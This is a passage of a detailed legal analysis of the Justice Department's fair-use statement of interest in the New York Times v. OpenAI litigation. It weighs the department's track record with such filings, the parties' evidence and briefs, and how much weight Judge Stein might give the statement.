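The division left out Supreme Court cases, which the Solicitor General handles, and any ruling that a higher court might still change. Two of the five defeats on MLex's list were on appeal, and in a third the parties had not said whether they would appeal. The other two may have been Supreme Court losses, such as *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), in which the government supported Apple.

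Waiting for appeals to finish is reasonable, but the five "avoided" outcomes are harder to justify. The spokesperson explained that the department sometimes files only to warn a judge against a party's mistaken argument, and that it considers the result a victory if the judge rules on other grounds, "whether they mention the erroneous argument or not". But the judge might never have intended to accept the argument.

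The department's success rate depends heavily on how unclear results are counted. It is 46% in Bartholomew's full set of cases, 76% if the 16 unclear ones are left out, and 85% if they all count as bad outcomes avoided. A success rate for these filings therefore means little without an explanation of how the unclear cases were counted.

### What judges do with the statements

In at least seven of the 19 matches, the judge did not cite the statement. Even a citation may reveal very little about what the judge thought of the statement, as four cases from 2019 show.

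The department got its clearest acknowledgement in *In re Railway Industry Employee No-Poach Antitrust Litigation*. Workers had accused makers of railway equipment of agreeing not to hire one another's staff. Although the department knew the subject well, having sued two of the companies the year before, the judge in Pennsylvania first explained why she would not dismiss the suit and then added that the department's statement supported her decision. Bartholomew told Bloomberg Law that some judges use statements this way, to show that the government agrees with a decision they were going to make anyway.

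In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders*, the city sued over the football team's planned move to Las Vegas. The department argued that lost tax revenue could not support an antitrust claim. Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero agreed, and cited the statement without comment. According to MLex, he had shown little interest in it at the hearing, where he remarked on the department lawyer's trip from Washington ("Wow, that is dedication") but did not call on him to speak. The case counts as a win for the department, but the team and the league were already asking the judge to dismiss the suit.

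The judge in *Seaman v. Duke University* did not mention the department's statement in the September 2019 order that Bartholomew cites. Danielle Seaman, a radiologist, had accused Duke and the University of North Carolina of agreeing not to hire each other's medical staff. The parties had settled by then, so the judge did not have to choose between their legal arguments, and the omission does not show that she thought the department was wrong.

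*FTC v. Qualcomm* could count as a defeat or a victory for the government. The FTC had accused Qualcomm of using its patent licences to protect a monopoly in modem chips. After the trial, the department asked Judge Lucy Koh to hold a hearing before ordering any remedy. She refused, noting that the department had waited until three months after the trial and had given no valid reason for a hearing. She then ruled against Qualcomm, so the FTC won the case even though the department didn't get its hearing.

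The department did better on appeal. The Ninth Circuit put part of Judge Koh's order on hold, as the department had urged, and in 2020 it reversed her entire decision. Bartholomew writes that the appeals court accepted the department's position and that Qualcomm avoided liability with the government's support. But Qualcomm was also arguing its own appeal, and the department had by then shifted its argument from the remedy to whether the company had broken the law. Bartholomew also reports that every patent-licensing case in her study ended the way the department wanted, which is true of *Qualcomm* only if the appeal counts.

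Judges can welcome these filings without relying on them. At a panel discussion in March 2019, Judge David Proctor said of government briefs that he was "not necessarily going to buy it, but I welcome it". Judge Beth Labson Freeman said she would view a request from a government antitrust agency differently from one by a private group. A few months later, the department filed a statement in a case before her about the testing of security software. She dismissed the suit on other grounds and did not address the department's arguments, MLex reports. The division's scoring method allows it to count such a ruling as a success.

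### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

The department chooses its cases, so a high success rate might only mean that it picks cases its side would have won anyway. Suppose 100 similar cases are pending. In 50 of them the law clearly favours the side the department prefers, and that side will win 45. It will win only five of the other 50. The department files statements in 20 of the favourable cases, and no judge reads them. Its side wins 18 of those 20 cases (90%) and 32 of the 80 cases without a statement (40%). The statements appear to have more than doubled the chance of winning, although they had no effect.

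The department may also choose cases it fears losing. Richard Powers, a former acting head of the Antitrust Division, told Bloomberg Law that it wants to give its views before a judge sets a precedent that could hamper later enforcement. If the department's side had a one-in-four chance in each of Bartholomew's 41 cases, it would have won about ten without a statement. The statements might then account for the other nine wins.

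The 46% figure is consistent with both explanations. Weil finds that the recent statements reflect the division's enforcement priorities, such as consumers' household costs, but cases involving those priorities can be easy or hard to win. To measure the statements' influence, a researcher would need to compare these cases with similar ones in which the department did not file, but Bartholomew and MLex counted only cases in which it had filed.

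A judge's opinion is better evidence of the department's influence than a matching result when the opinion adopts a point nobody else made, or changes a remedy and credits the department for the idea. Judge Chin's opinion on the Google Books settlement comes fairly close. He cited the department when he suggested an opt-in deal, but he had also heard many other objections.

A success rate that counts only wins and losses in the original case can also miss a filing's influence on later cases. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington dismissed an antitrust suit against Facebook by 48 state attorneys general, holding that they had waited too long to sue over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but he let the FTC's parallel case go ahead. According to Bartholomew, the judge drew on a brief from the Microsoft litigation in 2002, in which the department argued that states "do not stand on equal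 footing" with the federal government as antitrust enforcers.

### Civil rights cases

There are examples of outcomes in civil rights cases, but no comparable success rate. Zapana sorted the statements by subject but reported the outcomes of only some. In the Montana voting case, the department supplied a professor's testimony about Native Americans' access to polling places, but the judge refused to order the new voting sites the plaintiffs wanted.

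The department had more success in Yakima, Washington, where Latino residents argued that the way the city elected its council diluted their votes. The department filed a statement supporting them on 8 August 2014, and the judge ruled for them two weeks later. The case had been in litigation for two years by then, so the statement is unlikely to have decided it.

In Ohio, the department supported a challenge to cuts in early voting, and the trial judge blocked the cuts in September 2014. The Supreme Court put his order on hold before the end of the month, so Ohioans voted that November under the rules the department had opposed. Someone counting trial rulings would still record the case as a win for the department.

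The challenge to New York's stop-and-frisk tactics is another apparent success for the department. It had asked for an independent monitor if the judge found the tactics unconstitutional, and she appointed one. But the plaintiffs also wanted a monitor, so, as in the Raiders case, the outcome doesn't show whether the department's filing influenced the judge.

These cases may also understate a statement's effect. A defendant might settle because the government sided against it, but a settlement is hard to count as a win or a loss.

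### Newer statements

Bartholomew's success rate now covers only about half of the department's antitrust statements. Wiggin and Dana's *Uptick in DOJ Antitrust Division Statements of Interest* (2026) counts eight in 2023, nine in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The Justice Department lists ten more for 2026, up to early July. That makes 40 filings since her data ended, and no published count appears to cover their results.

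In May 2024, David Lawrence, the Antitrust Division's policy director, and Ann O'Brien, a former division lawyer, disagreed about how well the department's statements of interest were working, though neither gave figures. Lawrence told Bloomberg Law that the programme was showing judges' willingness to apply antitrust law to modern markets. The division could cite a 2022 ruling in Illinois, where a judge agreed with its statement that an antitrust exemption did not protect universities accused of fixing financial aid. O'Brien saw the start of a "backlash" and thought judges were relying on the statements less as their number grew.

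Three cases about pricing software give some support to both. In each, the department argued that competitors could break the law by letting shared software guide their prices.

- In the RealPage case in Tennessee, about apartment rents, the judge let most of the tenants' claims proceed in December 2023. He declined to treat the alleged scheme as automatically illegal, as the department had urged.
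- In the Caesars case in New Jersey, about hotel rooms in Atlantic City casinos, the judge dismissed the suit in September 2024.
- In the Yardi case in Washington state, also about rents, the judge let the suit proceed in December 2024 and did treat the alleged scheme as automatically illegal.

Similar arguments from the department led to a partial win, a loss and a full win within a year, though the cases differed in their facts and in what the plaintiffs could allege about how the companies used the software.

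Early rulings after the department's 2025 statements were also mixed. In January, just before President Biden left office, the department objected to a cap on payments to athletes in a college sports settlement. The judge approved the settlement in June with the cap in place. Also in January, the department and the FTC filed a statement in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. The judge denied Musk a preliminary injunction, but the agencies had explained the law without saying who should win, so the ruling was neither a win nor a loss for them.

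The Trump administration's first statements that year did better. In March the department supported healthcare providers who accused the data company MultiPlan and several insurers of colluding to underpay them, and a judge in Illinois let their antitrust claims proceed in June. In May the department and the FTC supported Texas and other states, which were suing BlackRock and two other investment firms for allegedly using their shares in coal companies to reduce output. The judge let most of the claims proceed in August. Both rulings meant only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, and the plaintiffs could still lose.

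### The Solicitor General's record

The government does much better in the Supreme Court. Zapana cites Lee Epstein's study of the Solicitor General's amicus briefs there between 1952 and 1991. The side the government supported won at least 65.1% of the time under every president, peaking at 87.5% under Kennedy. *Solicitor General's Mixed Record of Success in the Supreme Court's Copyright Cases* (Samuelson, 2024) puts the average at 75%, and at more than 90% in patent cases.

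Zapana uses Epstein's figures to suggest that government statements can be "enormously persuasive" in trial courts too. This is a big leap, because part of the Solicitor General's success comes from the kind of cases the Supreme Court takes. The justices overturn the lower court in roughly two-thirds of the cases they decide, so anyone who always backed the side bringing the appeal would usually back the winner without persuading anybody. The Solicitor General also has at least one appeals court opinion to study before choosing a side.

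The office also deals with the same nine justices year after year and has a reputation with them to protect. Statements of interest go to hundreds of trial judges, many of whom rarely see one. The justices can change the law, but a trial judge must follow the appeals court even if the government has a better argument. The Supreme Court also usually answers the legal question it agreed to hear. A trial court may never reach the question the government addressed, because the case may settle first or fail for another reason.

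Claudia De Palma and Karen Lindell studied 558 amicus briefs in federal trial court cases that began in 2019. They found that these briefs closely resemble those filed in appellate courts in substance and role, according to Temple Law, where De Palma teaches. The study covered briefs from all kinds of outsiders, not just the government, and trial and appellate courts can still respond differently to similar briefs.

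Even in the Supreme Court, the government's success depends heavily on the subject. Samuelson reviewed all 31 copyright cases the justices had agreed to hear since 1984. The Solicitor General was very persuasive on procedure and on constitutional challenges to copyright statutes, but less so on remedies and on what copyright law protects. Samuelson found that the government's argument was highly persuasive to a majority in only one of the ten cases in that last group, *Warhol*.

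In some of the other nine cases, the Court reached the result the government wanted, but for reasons other than the government's. A count of outcomes, like the one in Bartholomew's study, would include those cases as successes. The government's record has improved slightly since Samuelson wrote, because the justices stayed close to its position in *Cox v. Sony*. The record is still far below the 75% average, and fair use is among the copyright questions on which the government has had the most trouble persuading the Court.

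## What weight the filing can claim before Judge Stein

By early December 2026, Judge Stein had not ruled on fair use, and he is not known to have mentioned the Justice Department's statement in any order. The parties finished their summary judgment briefs in November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and he still had to schedule a hearing. In the three months after the filing, the news publishers asked him to disregard it, OpenAI quoted it in public, and dozens of outsiders submitted their own briefs.

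### The evidence that came later

On 4 September, three days after the government's filing, OpenAI, Microsoft and both groups of plaintiffs asked for summary judgment. The news publishers' motion covers only training. According to the Authors Guild, the book authors want the judge to find that the companies infringed by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other "as currency". The department took a position only on the copying for training.

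The motions introduced evidence that the department had not used. The department had relied on a news article to show that Times writers use LLMs. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the news cases describes ChatExplorer, a tool through which the Times uses OpenAI's models.

The US Department of Justice also wrote that "at most a very small fraction of outputs" would reveal protected text, without giving a number. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word copies from the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found even lower rates. Some of those experts also tried to get the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models unavailable to the public. They recovered some text from fewer than 2.6% of the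 works.

The department had offered no evidence on market harm. Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, used data on individual users to test whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT, and he found no effect. The publishers' experts criticised his analysis but, according to OpenAI, took no measurements of their own.

All of this is one side's description, and outsiders cannot check much of it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that redactions in the public versions cover traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' comments.

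The only AI training rulings the department cited were the two from California, where AI companies had won on training. It filed too early to discuss the Third Circuit's decision against Ross, the legal research start-up, but it could have addressed the February 2025 trial ruling that the appeals court upheld. OpenAI answered the publishers' motion on 23 October, after the Third Circuit had ruled, and argued that its own case was different from Ross's, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

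### The publishers' reply

On 28 September the Times and the other four news publishers in the case filed a 21-page response to the government's statement. They told Judge Stein that the statement deserves "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The book authors did not join the response.

The publishers first complained that the statement of interest came too early, before the parties had filed their evidence. Opponents of such statements usually complain that they came too late. The publishers are right that the department knew little about the facts, but some of the later evidence, at least as OpenAI presents it, supports what the department had assumed about outputs. Either way, Judge Stein can now take those facts from experts whom both sides have questioned, so he has no reason to take them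 from the department.

They also said the department did not engage with the Copyright Office's report on AI training. That is too strong, because the department disputed the office's view of dilution in a footnote and answered one of its arguments. The office had quoted the Supreme Court's question about what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant did. The department replied that the competition must still come from the specific use in dispute and involve works similar enough to be substitutes.

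The publishers have a point about everything else in the report. The department did not respond to the office's view that some training is much more transformative than other training, although that view concerns the stage the department chose to discuss. It also did not address what the office wrote about pirated sources, which the publishers single out. The law firm Sterne Kessler likewise thinks the statement "sidesteps" the question of pirated training data.

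The publishers also object that the statement departs from the White House's March 2026 framework, which encouraged licensing. The department described that part of the framework, including its ideas for collective licensing. Congress could make voluntary licensing easier without requiring AI companies to buy licenses, so the two documents are compatible on this point. The publishers have better grounds to object to the department's shortened quotation, which left out the White House's acknowledgement that there are arguments on the other side.

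The publishers added that licence fees are small compared with what AI developers spend, and that licences already exist. This is a good answer to the claim that fees would hold OpenAI back, but it is less convincing on competition. The department was concerned that only the largest companies could pay, and a fee that OpenAI would barely notice might still be too much for a start-up.

Finally, the publishers argued that Judge Stein must decide fair use for himself on the evidence in the case. They are right, and the department itself wrote that fair use depends on the facts of each case. This means he owes the department no deference, but he can still find its arguments convincing, particularly on whether dilution counts as market harm, which is mostly a question of law.

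### How OpenAI and Microsoft use it

Neither of OpenAI's two opening briefs lists the statement among the authorities cited, and neither does Microsoft's opening brief in the book cases, *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026). The companies had only three days to add it, so the omission is weak evidence of how useful they found it. They also had less need of it because they had already made the same arguments on transformation and dilution at greater length.

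OpenAI's and Microsoft's briefs cite more of the Second Circuit decisions that Judge Stein has to follow, which makes them more helpful to him in that respect. The department relied on only one fair use decision from that court, the 2015 ruling for Google Books. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the book cases, also cited *Romanova* and the 2024 ruling against the Internet Archive, which had lent out scanned books online. Microsoft cited *Texaco*, the main precedent on lost licence fees. The department discussed none of the last three.

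The department's argument could even hurt OpenAI in the book cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a shadow library. It argues that downloading them was "part of a single transformative use", so the download is fair use if the training is. Microsoft similarly calls the way a company obtained its copy "incidental". But the department insisted that judges examine each use separately, and it described acquisition as a distinct stage that might raise its own legal questions.

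The book authors could quote that passage against OpenAI. It wouldn't settle the matter, because the department did not say that acquisition and training must be separate uses, and Judge Chhabria had assessed Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for. Still, OpenAI would find it awkward to reject the government's method for downloads while praising it for outputs.

The statement is also no help with Browse, the OpenAI service that looks up web pages to answer users' questions. OpenAI spent more pages of its news brief defending Browse than defending training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Judge Stein could agree with Wikimedia without rejecting anything in the government's filing.

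OpenAI has used the statement more openly outside court. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a company post of 30 October that excerpts 20 filings supporting fair use, with the government's last. The post leaves out Wikimedia and the briefs supporting the publishers. The 2026 entries in OpenAI's public account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, list its own motions, several court orders and the October post, but not the government's filing. So far OpenAI has treated the statement as one endorsement among many and has not publicly claimed any special authority for it.

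### Fifty-six other briefs

Hendrix reports that Judge Stein approved 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. The department had filed its statement of interest two months earlier without asking for approval. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria had received six amicus briefs.

The publishers and authors have the support of the Association of American Publishers, the record industry, the Hollywood actors' and writers' unions, PEN America and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The companies have the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations, technology trade groups and the image generator Midjourney. Several filers, including Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag, backed neither side, though OpenAI included an excerpt from Sag's brief in its post.

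Many of these briefs overlap with the government's. One trade group called training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate". Edward Lee, whose essay supplied the department's argument that nobody owns a genre, also filed a brief, so Judge Stein can read that argument from the person who developed it. The Chamber of Progress, which had asked the administration for help in 2025, filed one as well.

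Unlike the other outsiders, the government can speak for the executive branch on national security and foreign competition, so Judge Stein may read its brief with particular care. Fischer and Flynn write that such statements can "hold significant weight" even though they are not binding. But most of this statement is about copyright law, and the judge now has dozens of briefs on that subject from specialists.

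### The Skidmore factors applied

The *Skidmore* factors are meant for agencies that administer a statute, so they do not strictly govern a Justice Department brief, but they are still a sensible way to judge how much respect a government opinion deserves.

The department does poorly on care. The filing's pages on the fair use factors are clear and cite the leading Supreme Court cases. But the department left out the trial ruling against Ross and most of the Second Circuit's relevant decisions, and it shortened two important quotations in ways that helped its argument. It also apparently did not consult the Copyright Office or the Patent and Trademark Office, and the filing reportedly surprised both. The argument may still be right, but Judge Stein cannot assume that the government's own copyright specialists tested it before it reached him.

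The reasoning is better, though uneven. The department has good support for calling training transformative and a strong argument that competition from dissimilar works is not a copyright harm. Its argument for separating training completely from outputs is weaker.

Sag suggests a more moderate rule. He does not think a transformative purpose could justify training a model that produced infringing text in very large volumes during ordinary use. OpenAI would easily pass that test at the rates it reports. Judge Stein could therefore reject the department's strict separation of training from outputs and still reach the same conclusion. A judge who wants to rule for OpenAI would probably find Sag's rule safer, because it would survive if an appeals court decided that outputs are relevant.

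Consistency is the department's weakest factor. The US Copyright Office's *Amicus Briefs Archive* lists the government's briefs in *Google v. Oracle* and *Warhol*, and in both cases the government argued against fair use. Neither case involved AI, and a lawyer can reconcile those positions with the current filing, but they do not show a settled government view that favours copying. The White House first stated its view on AI training in March 2026, only six months before the filing, and the Copyright Office had taken a different view of market harm in 2025.

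A position gains some weight if the government holds it consistently. It is unclear whether the department has filed in any other AI training cases since September. Repeating the argument before other judges would help a little to show consistency, but the next administration could still abandon it.

The last factor, the power to persuade, depends on the issue. The filing is most persuasive on dilution, where the case law mostly supports it and the facts matter least. It is much less persuasive on licence fees and national security, where the department relied on general warnings.

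On dilution, the filing deserves roughly the weight of a competent amicus brief, and on most other points it deserves less. The publishers are close to right about the facts, though "no weight at all" is too harsh. The legal argument would be just as good if another group had submitted the same nineteen pages.

### How it could still affect the outcome

Judge Stein could adopt the department's reasoning and cite its filing, but the citation would be hard to interpret, as in the railway workers' case. If he ruled for OpenAI without mentioning the department, its influence would be almost impossible to detect, because he could have taken the same points from OpenAI, Microsoft or several of the 56 briefs.

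The department's most distinctive contribution may be its footnote on remedies, which cites *Trump v. CASA* (2025) to argue that a few copied passages could not justify cutting off a whole technology. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court held that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Neither OpenAI's opening briefs nor Microsoft's in the book cases cite the decision, which is understandable because a company that expects to win has no reason to discuss remedies. If the plaintiffs won and asked for an order against the models, the department could return with evidence about the consequences.

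The filing might also affect settlement talks. Insurance Journal reported that the filing "could bolster tech companies as they fight the claims". Both sides have a lot to lose. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a ruling for the Times could "wreak havoc" on AI companies' business models, while a ruling for the companies could make it harder for publishers to control and charge for the use of their work.

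The news publishers want damages for each of the 10.8 million articles they say the companies took. The Copyright Act normally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes the publishers' ownership or registration of millions of those articles and their right to count damages article by article. With so much money at stake, even a slightly better chance of winning could change what a company is willing to pay.

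The statement probably gives OpenAI only modest leverage. Four weeks after it was filed, the Third Circuit's decision against Ross strengthened the plaintiffs' position, and an appeals court ruling carries more authority than a government brief, even outside its circuit. The statement is least useful to OpenAI on pirated books, which were the subject of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A lawyer for the authors could point out that the department did not defend downloading from Library Genesis.

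An appeal would give the government its best chance to influence the law. The losing side will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, though it might not be able to do so immediately if the ruling left damages for trial. The government could file a brief there without anyone's permission. The appeals court would review the legal part of the fair use ruling afresh, and it could say whether its own *Romanova* decision leaves room for dilution, while Judge Stein can only interpret that decision.

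The Solicitor General would have to approve a government brief in the Second Circuit, and nobody from that office signed the September filing. Before deciding, the Solicitor General could read Judge Stein's opinion and the evidence he relied on, and could ask the Copyright Office, whose lawyers signed the government's briefs in *Google v. Oracle* and *Warhol*, whether they would sign this one. If the Solicitor General repeated the department's argument with the support of those lawyers, the Second Circuit would have much better reason to treat it as the considered view of the United States. If the Solicitor General stayed out or took a narrower position, OpenAI's opponents would certainly mention it.
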